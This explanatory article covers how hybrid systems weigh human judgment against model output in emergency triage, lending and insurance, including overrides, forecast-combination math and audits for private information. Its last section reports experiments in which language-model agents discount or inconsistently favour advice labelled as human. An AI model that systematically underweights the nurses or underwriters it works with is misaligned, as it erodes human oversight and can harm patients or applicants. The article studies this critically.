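# When AI Discounts Human Judgment in Clinical Triage and Financial Risk Decisions

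## What is a hybrid decision system, and who sets the weight on human judgment?

A hybrid decision system uses both a model's output and a person's judgment to make one decision. Hospitals use such systems to sort emergency patients, and banks use them to decide on loans. The model may be a nine-item checklist, a statistical score or a large language model. The person may be a nurse, a physician, a loan officer or an analyst.

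The weight on human judgment is how far the final decision moves when the person's judgment changes and everything else stays the same. If a nurse raises an estimate of a patient's risk from 10 to 50 percent, and the system's final estimate rises from 20 to 30 percent, the weight is one quarter. For a yes-or-no decision, the weight is how often the outcome would flip if the person had said the opposite. Job titles are a poor guide to the weight, because a nurse who has the formal right to decide but accepts whatever is on the screen carries almost none.

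### A patient and a borrower

Triage means sorting patients by urgency to decide whom to treat first. Most American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which rates urgency, or acuity, from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) gives the nurse four questions to answer in order. The first is whether the patient needs a lifesaving intervention right now, which means level 1. The second is whether the patient is likely to get worse, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress, any of which means level 2. For the remaining patients, the third is how many kinds of resources the case will take, such as laboratory tests, imaging or intravenous fluids. Several means level 3, one means level 4, and none means level 5. The last is whether the vital signs are abnormal enough to reconsider the level.

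*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a triage aid adopted by three emergency departments in one American health system. For example, a 74-year-old woman arrives by car and reports feeling weak since the morning. The nurse records her complaint and measures her pulse, breathing rate, oxygen, temperature and blood pressure. The model combines this information with her age, sex, means of arrival and active medical problems to estimate the probability of three outcomes: critical care (intensive care or death in hospital), emergency surgery, and admission to the hospital. High probabilities of critical care or surgery trigger a recommendation of level 1 or 2, and the probability of admission guides the choice among levels 3, 4 and 5. The recommended level appears in the nurse's workflow within seconds, with an explanation in ordinary language. For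 this woman it might be level 3, because her pulse is 84 and her oxygen is normal.

The nurse can see things the model has no field for. The woman's skin is grey and damp, and she is breathing with visible effort. She also takes a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart, so a pulse of 84 is less reassuring than it looks. The Emergency Nurses Association warns that age and medication can blunt an older patient's normal responses to illness. Nurses who use this aid can choose a different level from the one it suggests, and this nurse enters level 2. That choice immediately affects the woman's care, because high-acuity patients get priority for evaluation, while patients at level 3 typically wait longer and those at levels 4 and 5 commonly go to a fast track.

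The nurse's judgment entered this decision twice. The first time, which is easy to miss, was in choosing whether to describe the woman's trouble as "weakness" or "shortness of breath." Both descriptions are fair, but the choice changed the model's input.

The loan case starts with credit underwriting, in which a lender decides who is eligible for credit. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, describes the usual steps in *Retail Lending* (2021), a handbook for its examiners. Suppose a self-employed carpenter applies for a car loan. The bank takes the credit history from a credit bureau, and income, housing and employment from the application form. A credit score based on the bureau data predicts future payment. Software then applies the bank's rules on credit standards, loan amounts and pricing to the application, and returns one of four results: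 auto-approve, auto-decline, recommended approve or recommended decline.

When the result is automatic, nobody at the bank considers this particular carpenter. Managers used their judgment months earlier, when they approved the criteria. According to the OCC, most decisions on unsecured loans are automatic, and many bank managers like this because it is cheap. Recommended results generally go to an employee for manual underwriting.

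The carpenter's score falls just short of the cutoff and public records show a court judgment, so the result is "recommended decline". The underwriter phones and learns that the judgment came from a dispute with a supplier over bad timber, that the carpenter has since paid it, and that two local builders have given the carpenter steady work for years. Lenders call this soft information, meaning private information that is hard to record as numbers. The underwriter approves the loan and the bank pays it out.

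### Overrides and errors

Both the nurse's level 2 and the underwriter's approval are overrides, decisions by a person that depart from the model's recommendation. Banks distinguish low-side overrides, which approve applications below the cutoff score, from high-side overrides, which refuse applications at or above it. The OCC measures the low-side rate as approvals below the cutoff divided by all applicants below the cutoff, so a bank that approves 5 of 100 such applicants has a rate of 5 percent.

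The reason for an override matters as much as its direction. OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) separates policy overrides, which follow a special management rule for certain applications, from informational overrides, which use facts missing from the model, and intuitive overrides, which come from "gut feeling". The carpenter's loan is an informational override because it rests on private information, meaning facts the person can perceive or learn that are absent from the model's data. If the underwriter had merely liked the carpenter's voice, the override would have been intuitive, but the file might look much the same. This is one reason the agency wanted banks to track each kind separately and measure how the loans turned out.

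Undertriage is rating a patient as less urgent than the patient is, and overtriage is rating a patient as more urgent. To count them, analysts compare the ratings with some later standard of who was truly urgent. These invented figures for 1,000 patients show the arithmetic:

| | Rated urgent | Rated not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly urgent | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not urgent | 90 | 810 | 900 |

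Sensitivity is the share of truly urgent patients who get an urgent rating, here 80 of 100, or 80 percent. Specificity is the share of non-urgent patients who get a non-urgent rating, here 810 of 900, or 90 percent. The 20 urgent patients rated non-urgent are undertriaged, and the 90 non-urgent patients rated urgent are overtriaged. Despite the 90 percent specificity, more than half of the 170 urgent ratings are wrong, because non-urgent patients are so much more common. A lower threshold for "urgent" would reduce undertriage but increase overtriage. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad a missed heart attack is compared with an occupied bed, which statistics alone can't determine.

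A lender can draw the same table with "would default" in place of "truly urgent" and "refused" in place of "rated urgent". But a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay, so the lender cannot fill in the "refused" column, and its loss figures do not include the good customers it turned away.

### Where the weight is set

Four things fix the weight on human judgment, and in most organisations different people control each of them.

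The model's designers are the first to set the weight on human judgment, through their choice of inputs and training labels. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which helps physicians decide whether a patient with bleeding in the gut needs to stay in hospital. The score has nine inputs, and two patients with the same nine values get the same score, however different they look to the physician who examines them. Anything else the physician notices has zero weight in the score and can affect the decision only if someone adds it afterwards.

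Training labels also affect the weight on human judgment, but less visibly. The triage aid that Levin and colleagues describe learns to predict critical care, surgery and admission. These are proxy labels, recorded outcomes that stand in for what matters, which here is urgency. A patient with anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, may need adrenaline within minutes and then go home the same day. The Emergency Nurses Association counts this patient as level 1 and tells nurses to ignore the likelihood of discharge, but the training data would show none of the three outcomes. A nurse who correctly rates the patient as urgent may therefore look wrong when compared with the labels. Admission is also a physician's decision, so past human judgments can strongly influence a model that gives little weight to the current nurse's judgment.

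The system then combines the opinions, using either a formula or an AI agent. A formula might take three quarters of the model's estimate and one quarter of the nurse's. Someone has chosen these weights explicitly, so they can be looked up, and the best choice depends on how accurate the two judgments are and how far their errors overlap. An AI agent here means a large language model that receives several inputs, including human advice, and produces the final answer. For example, an insurer might give an agent a fraud score, a repair estimate from image software, and a note from a claims adjuster who inspected the car and thinks the damage is genuine. No one has written down a weight for the adjuster's opinion. The weight depends on the agent's training and the wording of its instructions, and the insurer may not know what it is. The practical way to find out is to reverse the adjuster's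 note, keep everything else the same, and see whether the answer changes.

The third place where the weight on human judgment is set is in workplace rules, which cover which decision stands if nobody acts, who must sign, and what happens to staff who disagree and turn out to be wrong. *Mobile Decision Support Tool for Emergency Departments and Mass Casualty Incidents (EDIT)* describes a tool for triage after a chemical release. The nurse scans a patient's barcode, reads the recommendation and sets the final category, but must give a rationale only when disagreeing. The nurse has full formal authority, but having to write a rationale makes each override a little harder when patients are waiting. There is a decent argument for the requirement, since hospitals learn what their models miss from written reasons. Discipline is a stronger deterrent, because a nurse who expects a reprimand for ignoring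 a sepsis alert will obey more of them.

Banks have used cruder ways to set the weight on human judgment. In the 1997 bulletin, the OCC told them to set maximum override rates and specify who may override a score and when. It worried that too many overrides would defeat the purpose of having a model. It also worried about discrimination, because staff who approve a low-scoring applicant from one group but refuse an equally low-scoring applicant from another may be breaking fair lending law. Some banks sent applicants with middling scores, 190 to 210 in the bulletin's example, to an analyst. The analyst's judgment can decide cases within such a band, but the analyst might never see an applicant who scores a point or two outside it. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded the bulletin in April 2026, but who has authority over credit decisions is still a question for banks. OCC's *Lending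 and Loan Portfolio Risk Management* (2026), issued that July, covers automated credit approval under the heading of lending authorities.

Finally, the weight on human judgment depends on the person's own readiness to yield. In the example of the woman with grey skin, the nurse thinks level 2, sees level 3 on the screen, hesitates, and enters 3, although no rule requires it. This tendency to follow a machine's output even when one's own evidence points the other way is called automation bias. It is nearly impossible to distinguish from honest agreement in the hospital's records, because in both cases the nurse's entry matches the recommendation. Nurses can also yield to other people. The Emergency Nurses Association says that colleagues pressing a triage nurse to downgrade a patient because the department is crowded is a dangerous but not uncommon practice.

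Nurses are often right to yield to a system's estimate. The Emergency Nurses Association warns that bias about race, age or gender can make a nurse ignore critical cues, and a nurse who yields to a better-informed estimate has made no mistake. Yielding is automation bias only when good evidence contradicts the estimate.

### Meehl and the broken leg

This debate began long before AI models were used in triage. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a forecast. In clinical prediction an expert combines the facts in their head, while in statistical prediction a formula or table combines them. Meehl concluded that the roughly 20 comparisons available at the time strongly favored the statistical method. According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of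 Meehl's contribution, that conclusion has held up extremely well. In a 1996 preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl pointed to a meta-analysis (a pooling of earlier studies) by Grove and colleagues, in which no more than 5 percent of 136 studies favored the clinician.

Many of the formulas that outperformed clinicians were very simple. They did better partly because they always give the same answer for the same facts. Clinicians objected that group frequencies reveal nothing about an individual patient. Meehl replied that clinicians still have to decide under uncertainty, and that following the group's odds leads to fewer mistakes over many patients.

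Meehl also described a case where human judgment should override the formula. Suppose an equation gives a professor a 90 percent chance of going to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that the professor has just broken a leg. No sensible person would stick with 90 percent. The equation is sound, but it omits broken legs because they are too rare to include, and this one is decisive.

This example sets a demanding standard because the fact is certain, its effect on the outcome is nearly certain, and the formula has no access to it. The woman's grey, damp skin comes fairly close to that standard. The carpenter's explanation of the lawsuit is further from it, since the explanation might be untrue, and an underwriter's warm feeling about an applicant does not come close.

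Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, point out that algorithms can be more accurate than experts even when the experts have richer information. In such cases, person and model together can do better than either alone, which is called complementarity. This depends on the person overriding the model for real "broken legs", meaning decisive facts the model doesn't account for, and for little else. An expert who thinks they see one in every third patient can easily lose more accuracy than the model would have lost by missing the real ones.

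## How much weight should human judgment get?

Suppose an insurer wants to know what a damaged car will cost to repair. A claims adjuster who has inspected the car estimates $4,000, and a model that works from photographs estimates $3,000. The insurer could use just one of these estimates or take a weighted average of the two. Under a few assumptions, it can calculate exactly how much weight the adjuster's estimate should get.

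One assumption is that both estimates are unbiased, meaning each one's errors average out to zero over many cars. The other is that the insurer wants the smallest average squared error. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so one error of $1,000 counts as much as a hundred errors of $100.

The answer then depends on three numbers. The adjuster's standard error, h, is the typical size of the adjuster's errors, and a is the model's standard error. The third number, r, is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 when the adjuster's error on a car doesn't help predict the model's error, and 1 when the two errors are always in the same direction and in proportion.

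### The best weight for two estimates

Give the adjuster weight w and the model weight 1 − w. The error of the average is then w times the adjuster's error plus 1 − w times the model's. Since neither is biased, the average squared error equals the variance of that sum:

V = w²h² + (1 − w)²a² + 2w(1 − w)·r·h·a

The last term grows when the two tend to miss together. V is lowest where its slope is zero, so differentiate with respect to w and divide by 2:

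w·h² − (1 − w)·a² + (1 − 2w)·r·h·a = 0

Collecting the terms in w gives the best weight on the human:

w = (a² − r·h·a) / (h² + a² − 2·r·h·a)

Bates and Granger worked this out for pairs of forecasts in 1969. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the research since then, gives the version for any number of forecasts.

Now suppose the adjuster typically misses by $300 and the model by $200. In hundreds of dollars, h is 3 and a is 2. The adjuster alone has an error variance of 9, and the model alone has 4.

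| Correlation of errors (r) | Best weight on the adjuster (w) | Error variance at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 2.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 3.86 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 4.00 |

If the errors are unrelated, w is 4/13, or 0.31, and the best estimate for this car is about $3,308. Ignoring the adjuster would raise the insurer's error variance by 44 percent, from 2.77 to 4. The adjuster is less accurate than the model but still useful, because the two often err in opposite directions and their errors partly cancel.

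The more the errors overlap, the less they cancel when the two estimates are combined. The adjuster's weight reaches zero when r equals a/h, which here is 2/3. Above that point the formula gives the adjuster a negative weight (−0.24 at r = 0.8), so the insurer would move its estimate away from the adjuster's. This is mathematically correct, but using it in a claims department would require a lot of confidence in the measured correlation.

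So low accuracy alone doesn't justify ignoring someone. The insurer also has to know whether the person makes the same mistakes as the model, and it's easy to create shared mistakes by accident. An adjuster who works from the same photographs will tend to misjudge the same cars. One who sees the model's estimate before making their own will probably adjust towards it, so the second opinion will look reassuring but carry less information.

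In practice, the insurer has to estimate h, a and r from old claims, for example by fitting a regression of the final repair cost on the two estimates. If the weights must add up to one and the regression has no constant term, this gives the same answer as the formula. Adding a constant term can correct for an estimator who is always a bit high or low.

But correlations are hard to estimate well. According to *Forecast combinations*, Bates and Granger suggested ignoring them and weighting each forecast in inverse proportion to its past squared error, and later comparisons over many more series supported that advice. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) describes the related "forecast combination puzzle", in which simple combinations keep beating the theoretically optimal ones.

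These shortcuts are less accurate when the adjuster's and the model's errors are correlated. If the true correlation is 0.5 and the insurer ignores it, the adjuster gets a weight of 0.31 instead of 0.14, and the error variance is 4.05 instead of 3.86. The difference is small, but it makes the average slightly worse than the model alone. An equal average works well when the errors are unrelated, with an error variance of 3.25, but badly when the correlation is 0.5, with a variance of 4.75. It is a poor default when one of the two is clearly better and both use much the same evidence.

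People who combine the estimates in their heads also seem to neglect the correlation. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz studied radiologists who had AI predictions available, and the economics blog Marginal Revolution quotes their summary in *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and did not account for the overlap between the two. A radiologist who corrected only the first mistake would still count the evidence they share twice.

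The choice of squared error is questionable for triage because it treats overestimates and underestimates alike. *Forecast combinations* describes work by Elliott and Timmermann which found that the best weights depend strongly on how much worse it is to err in one direction than the other. A nurse who overrates many mild cases but almost never misses a critical one could deserve more weight than the formula gives.

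### Why one fixed weight fails

The calculation so far treats the model as equally reliable on every car. Suppose instead that 2 percent of cars have something the photographs cannot show, which shifts the model's estimate by $1,000. In half of these cars, the frame is bent behind an intact bumper, so the estimate is too low. In the other half, the damage is older than the accident, so the estimate is too high, and the model stays unbiased overall. The adjuster looks under the car and sees what the photographs missed, so the adjuster's accuracy doesn't change, and the adjuster's errors are still uncorrelated with the model's.

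The extra miss is 10 in hundreds of dollars, its square is 100, and 2 percent of 100 is 2. This raises the model's average squared error from 4 to 6, so the best constant weight on the adjuster becomes 6/15, or 0.40.

A constant weight of 0.40 on the adjuster is a poor fix. On a car with a bent frame, the model still has a weight of 0.60, so the combined estimate has a bias of 6, or $600. The model's average squared error on those cars is 104, so the right weight on the adjuster is 104 divided by 113, or 0.92. On the other 98 percent of cars, the right weight is still 0.31. The insurer therefore gives the adjuster slightly too much weight on most cars and far too little on those with bent frames. Across all cars, the constant weight gives an average squared error of 3.60, compared with 2.88 for using 0.92 on cars with bent frames and 0.31 on the rest.

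Switching only works if the adjuster can recognise hidden facts. When the adjuster imagines one on an ordinary car and is given the 0.92 weight, the expected squared error for that car rises from 2.77 to 7.65. False alarms on about 15 percent of ordinary cars would cancel the whole advantage over the constant weight. That limit is fairly generous, since by then about seven of every eight reported hidden facts would be imaginary, but it depends on how much the real ones change the cost. If they changed it by $500 instead of $1,000, the limit would be about 6 percent.

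Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) proved a stronger result in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*. In their model, combining a person and an algorithm with a constant weight never does better than the better of the two alone. A constant weight of 0.31 did beat both the model and the adjuster in the first example, because that example averages their predictions, while the paper averages their losses. When losses are averaged, the combined loss on any one type of case must lie between the human's and the algorithm's. Errors cannot cancel, so the combination can beat both only by giving more weight to whichever is better on each type of case. This assumption is too pessimistic for a repair estimate, but it is often about right for a yes-or-no decision, because there is no halfway point between admitting a patient and sending the patient home.

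In their worked example, doctors grade the severity of a disease. The doctors are off by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.5. Patients fall into two equally common types, and each cell below gives the figure for type 1 and then type 2.

| How the doctor uses the algorithm | Doctor's error | Algorithm's error | Weight on the doctor | Average combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the wrong party | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.79 |
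| Trusts the better party more | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Same weights, but strengths differ more | 1.15, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.45 |

The average weight on the doctor is 0.5 in every row, but the results range from worse than either party to better than both. An audit that reported only the average weight would miss this. Donahue and colleagues also give the general condition, which is that the weight on the human must rise in cases where the algorithm does unusually badly compared with the human, and by enough to make up for the human's lower average accuracy.

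Even in the last row, where the outcome is good, the combination is less accurate than the doctor alone for type 2 patients. It is off by 0.46, while the doctor alone was off by 0.35. Under the paper's assumptions, whenever the combination beats both parties on average, the human alone would have done better on some group of cases.

People don't always adjust the weight they give their own judgment when they should. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* reports an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's prediction in view. Participants tended to average their own figure with the algorithm's, using much the same weight whether or not they knew something valuable that the algorithm lacked. They relied on the algorithm too much when they had private information and too little when they had none, which raised prediction error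 by 20 to 61 percent. In a second experiment, telling participants which inputs the algorithm used cut error by 25 percent. That makes sense, because it is hard to tell whether the algorithm lacks a fact without knowing what information it uses.

The question people are asked also matters. An adjuster who gives a complete estimate adds the private fact, but also adds noise by reassessing everything the photographs already covered. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking instead how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it did not use. In the car example, the adjuster would report "add $1,000 for the frame" and suggest no change for ordinary cars. The paper proves, in simplified models of human error, that this question produces more accurate predictions than asking for a full forecast.

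### How to test for private information

All of this assumes that the person has information the algorithm lacks, and an employer would want to check whether that is true. Comparing their accuracy is not enough, because an algorithm that uses a blood test precisely can be more accurate than a physician who reads the same test crudely but also notices something at the bedside that is not in the algorithm's data.

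Under the statistical definition, a physician is using private information if their decision helps predict the outcome among patients who look identical to the algorithm. For this to happen, a fact hidden from the algorithm must affect the outcome, and the physician must act on that fact, not just notice it.

In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) turned this definition into a test. Using the nine inputs of the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, they applied it to emergency physicians' decisions to admit or discharge patients with acute bleeding in the gut.

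1. Pair up patients whose nine inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two decisions, so that each patient gets the decision the physician made for the other. Leave the outcomes where they are.
3. Count the errors in the altered records, meaning patients admitted without need and patients sent home who should have stayed.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and see how often the altered records contain as few errors as the real ones.

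If physicians use nothing beyond the nine inputs, chance determines which of two patients with identical inputs they admit, and swapping the two decisions should correct errors as often as it creates them. But if only one of the two needed urgent treatment and the physician admitted that patient and discharged the other, a swap creates two errors, a dangerous discharge and an unnecessary admission. If the real records contain fewer errors than nearly all of the altered ones, luck is a poor explanation for the difference.

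The study covered 3,617 patients at three hospitals between 2014 and 2018. It counted a patient as needing admission if the patient had an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and came back with bleeding within 30 days. About 42 percent met that standard. The comparison of accuracy did not flatter the physicians:

| Rule | Share admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
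|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

A nine-item checklist with a cutoff of 1 or 2 was more accurate than the physicians, with almost the same sensitivity. The cutoff of 7 has the best accuracy in the table but would be a bad policy, because it would send home 27 percent of the patients who needed care. Accuracy gives equal weight to a missed bleed and an unnecessary night in hospital, while the physicians evidently considered a missed bleed worse.

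The swap test gave a different result. Among 1,000 pairs with exactly matching inputs, 42 swaps would have added errors and only 2 would have removed them. If the human decisions reflected no private information, that would be about as unlikely as getting 42 heads in 44 tosses of a fair coin. Across all 1,808 available pairs, 265 of which matched only approximately, 66 swaps would have added errors and 4 would have removed them. The result holds whichever kind of error one considers worse, because every swap that changes the number of errors adds or removes one of each kind.

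The physicians therefore knew something that no algorithm could extract from those nine inputs. For example, they may have known whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score does not include blood thinners, and the patient's electronic record might not either, but a physician can ask.

The test shows that physicians have private information but gives little indication of how valuable it is. Only 44 of the 1,000 exact pairs were informative, partly because physicians admitted 86 percent of patients and so rarely treated two similar patients differently. The method also assumes that the physician's decision does not change the outcome. That assumption is questionable in medicine, but less so here because a gut specialist, not the emergency physician, usually decided whether an admitted patient needed an urgent procedure.

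In later work on the same patients, Alur and colleagues tried to measure how much physicians' decisions improve predictions. They sorted patients into seven groups within which simple decision trees could find no further differences in risk. They then predicted outcomes for 724 patients they had held back, with and without the physician's decision. Including the decision lowered the average squared error from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size. But the decisions were clearly informative for some ranges of scores, including 6 to 11 and just on either side of the cutoff of 2. We would expect this pattern if physicians' private information matters a lot for a few patients and hardly at all for most. It is also why some researchers propose consulting experts only on cases the model cannot tell apart.

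### The Mount Sinai nurses

The largest study that contrasts with this one found no benefit from human input. In *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025) asked triage nurses at six New York hospitals to predict whether each adult patient would be admitted. Over two months in 2024, they collected yes-or-no predictions from 574 nurses on 46,912 visits and compared them with the predictions of a model developed on emergency visits going back to 2019.

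The nurses correctly predicted whether a patient would be admitted 81.6 percent of the time. The model, set to predict admission for anyone with at least a 30 percent chance, was right 85.4 percent of the time. The comparison is fair because the model flagged 23 percent of patients at that cutoff and the nurses 24 percent. The model caught 70.8 percent of the patients who were later admitted, while the nurses caught 64.8 percent, and it raised fewer false alarms.

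The accuracy figures are less impressive than they sound, because only about 19 percent of these patients were admitted. A rule that always predicted "not admitted" would have been 80.6 percent accurate, one percentage point below the nurses. The model still caught more of the admissions than the nurses did, and nothing in the data suggests that the nurses were better.

The researchers then combined the model's prediction with the nurse's. They raised the model's cutoff to 50 percent, counted its output and the nurse's answer each as a vote, and predicted admission if more than half the votes were in favour. The combination scored 86.2 percent, compared with 86.7 percent for the model alone at the same cutoff. *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care*, the Mount Sinai hospital group's announcement, calls the lack of a gain surprising.

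This result is less surprising given the model's inputs. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score has nine items, whereas this model used age, vital signs, medical history, past visits, the nurse's own triage notes and the urgency level the nurse had assigned. "The model alone" therefore already included a lot of nursing judgment. The urgency level was among its three strongest single predictors. Given one admitted and one discharged patient, the part of the model that used only text ranked the admitted patient higher 86 percent of the time. If a nurse wrote "grey, sweating, looks unwell", the model already had that observation when the nurse answered yes or no. The model's errors and the nurse's probably overlapped a great deal, which pushes the formula's best weight on the nurse's answer towards zero.

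The yes-or-no format also lost information, because a nurse who is certain and a nurse who is guessing give the same answer. Nover and colleagues cite an earlier study by Cameron and colleagues in which nurses did worse than a simple score overall, but better than the score when they were confident. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) combine human and machine judgments in a way that accounts for how sure each is. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* collects a confidence rating with every human answer and estimates the correlation between human and machine from the data.

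The voting rule made this worse. The model's vote was "no" for a patient with a 49 percent chance of admission and for one with a 2 percent chance, although a nurse's "yes" should count for much more with the first patient. And if the model and the nurse had one vote each, a majority required both to vote "yes". The nurse could then cancel a predicted admission but never add one, so a nurse who spotted a broken leg in a patient the model rated at 20 percent would have changed nothing. This is a crude form of fixed weighting, and its failure is weak evidence about whether the nurses had private information. A swap test on pairs of patients with the same model probability would be a better check. Alur and colleagues ran that version of the test with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, pairing patients by score alone, and again found far more harmful swaps (71) than helpful ones (5).

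People in the two studies also predicted different things. In the bleeding study, the outcome was mostly something that happened to the patient or that another specialist decided later. At Mount Sinai, the outcome was admission, which is a physician's decision and only a proxy for whether the patient needed to be admitted. If a nurse correctly said "yes" for a patient whom the physician wrongly sent home, the nurse's prediction was counted as a mistake. *Accuracy of Triage Nurses in Predicting Patient Admissions*, a study at a community hospital, reduced this problem by also counting patients who died in the emergency department, or who went home and needed admission within 30 days.

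Nover and colleagues wanted to forecast how many beds a hospital will need in the next few hours. The physician's decision is the right target for that, because a patient takes up a bed whether or not they should be in it. The study's results are a good reason to use the model for this forecast and spare the nurses an extra question. They are much weaker evidence on whether to listen to a nurse who thinks a patient is sicker than they appear on the screen.

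## Do AI agents discount advice that is labelled human?

Researchers have to infer how much weight an AI agent gives human advice from its answers, because that weight isn't recorded anywhere. They usually change the label on a piece of advice and keep everything else the same. If an agent's answer moves less towards "$4,000" when the figure is labelled as a person's than when it is labelled as a machine learning model's, the label caused the difference.

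The results of such tests seem to conflict. Some agents give slightly less weight to human advice, while others adopt a human expert's wrong answer on questions they get right without advice.

### GPT-4 and the 1.5 points

In *Human aversion?*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) asked GPT-4 to merge each pair of numerical predictions into one, using data adapted from *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*. The prompt described the two sources as two humans, two machine learning models, one of each, or two unknown sources. Because language models tend to favour whatever comes first, the researchers ran each combination in both orders, with 200 rounds per condition.

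In each round, GPT-4 received the true value from the previous round, each source's performance in that round, and the two new predictions. It gave a final prediction, then scored its trust in each source and in its own answer. The researchers calculated the weight on each source from how close the final prediction came to it:

weight on human = |machine − final| / (|human − final| + |machine − final|)

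In the damaged car example, the adjuster estimates $4,000 and the model $3,000. If the agent settles on $3,250, its answer is $250 from the model's figure and $750 from the adjuster's, so the adjuster's weight is 250/1,000, or 25 percent, and the model's is 75 percent. When the answer is simply a weighted average of the two figures, this equals the weight one would find by changing the adjuster's estimate and measuring how much the answer moves. The formula misleads when the answer falls outside the two predictions. For a final figure of $2,800, it would still give the adjuster a weight of 14 percent, although the agent has moved from the model's $3,000 in the direction away from the adjuster's estimate.

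An unknown source that made no error in the previous round got a weight of about 61 out of 100. Compared with an unknown source, the labels changed weight and stated trust by the following numbers of points. Asterisks mark differences that are statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| | Weight, human label | Weight, machine label | Stated trust, human label | Stated trust, machine label |
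|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sources had large errors | −1.5* | −0.2 | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| Both sources had small errors | −1.2* | −0.2 | −2.4* | −1.4* |

The two sources were about equally accurate, so the best statistical weight for each was one half, and the agent was mistaken to give advice less weight because it was labelled human. The mistake was very small. On a $1,000 disagreement about a car, 1.5 percentage points of weight move the final estimate by $15. Past performance mattered far more. In the large-error condition, each unit of error in the previous round lowered a source's weight by 0.29 points, so the human label had the same effect as about five extra units of error, compared with an average error of between 34 and 39 units implied by the regression.

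The true effect may be somewhat larger, because the analysis pools all four kinds of pair. Two humans in the same pair must average a weight of 50, so including those rounds dilutes any discount. If each kind of pair had the same number of rounds, the split in the human-versus-machine pairs would be about 48 to 52.

Several of the paper's claims are stronger than its tables support. The coefficient and standard error for the 1.5-point effect support significance only at the 5 percent level, not the 1 percent level that Feng and colleagues report. More importantly, their estimates don't support their conclusion that GPT-4 penalises human errors more severely than algorithmic ones. When they let the effect of past error differ by label, the penalty per unit of error was 0.226 points for an unknown source, 0.289 for a human source and 0.301 for a machine source. If anything, the penalty was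 heavier for the machine label than for the human one, though the difference is far too small to matter.

With no past error, the machine label had a 2.8-point advantage over an unknown source, while the human label's 1.0-point advantage was indistinguishable from zero. Feng and colleagues write that the machine source is penalised only when its error is extremely high. But by their own coefficients, it drops below the unknown source at an error of about 37 units, which is roughly the average.

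They also argue that the agent's trust scores don't reliably indicate the weight it uses. In the large-error condition, weight fell significantly but stated trust did not fall significantly. However, the estimated change in trust was −1.0 with a standard error of 0.8, so the data are also consistent with a fall of 1.5 points, the same as the fall in weight. In the small-error condition, stated trust in the human source fell by more than the weight did. A gap between trust scores and weights is worth checking for, but this experiment is weak evidence of one.

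In a third condition, the two sources had different errors. The first column of results for this condition is identical to the small-error results, which looks like a copying mistake. In the other two columns, the penalty for the human label is 1.6 points, and 2.5 points when the less accurate source came second. Feng and colleagues take this to mean that coming second increases the penalty, but the difference is well within sampling error.

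Feng and colleagues did not test two of their practical conclusions. They suggest that calling the person a "human expert" would reduce the bias, but they tested only the human, machine and unknown labels. They also warn that an AI system that dismisses a nurse's triage recommendation could delay treatment, and that undervaluing human risk assessments could amplify systemic biases in finance. GPT-4 triaged no patients and assessed no loans in this study. The warnings may be right, but they are extrapolations from a shift of a point or two in a prediction task.

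### Trust scores and $100 bets

A much larger bias appeared when models had to choose between a person and an algorithm. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) reports mid-2024 tests of eight models released in 2023 or 2024: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet, and a small and a large version each of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

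The researchers first asked each model to rate its trust in a human expert and in an algorithm, from 1 to 100, on 27 tasks, from piloting a plane to recommending music. Every model rated the human higher on average, by margins from 5 points for Claude 3 Sonnet to 31 for the large Llama 3.

The models then placed bets in six tasks. In the heart disease task, the prompt listed ten past patients with a cardiologist's prediction, an algorithm's prediction and the actual outcome for each. The model had to bet $100 on either the cardiologist or the algorithm to predict the next patient's outcome correctly. One predictor was 90 percent accurate and the other 50 percent. The human was the more accurate one in half of the trials, so a model that relied only on the record would bet on the human half the time.

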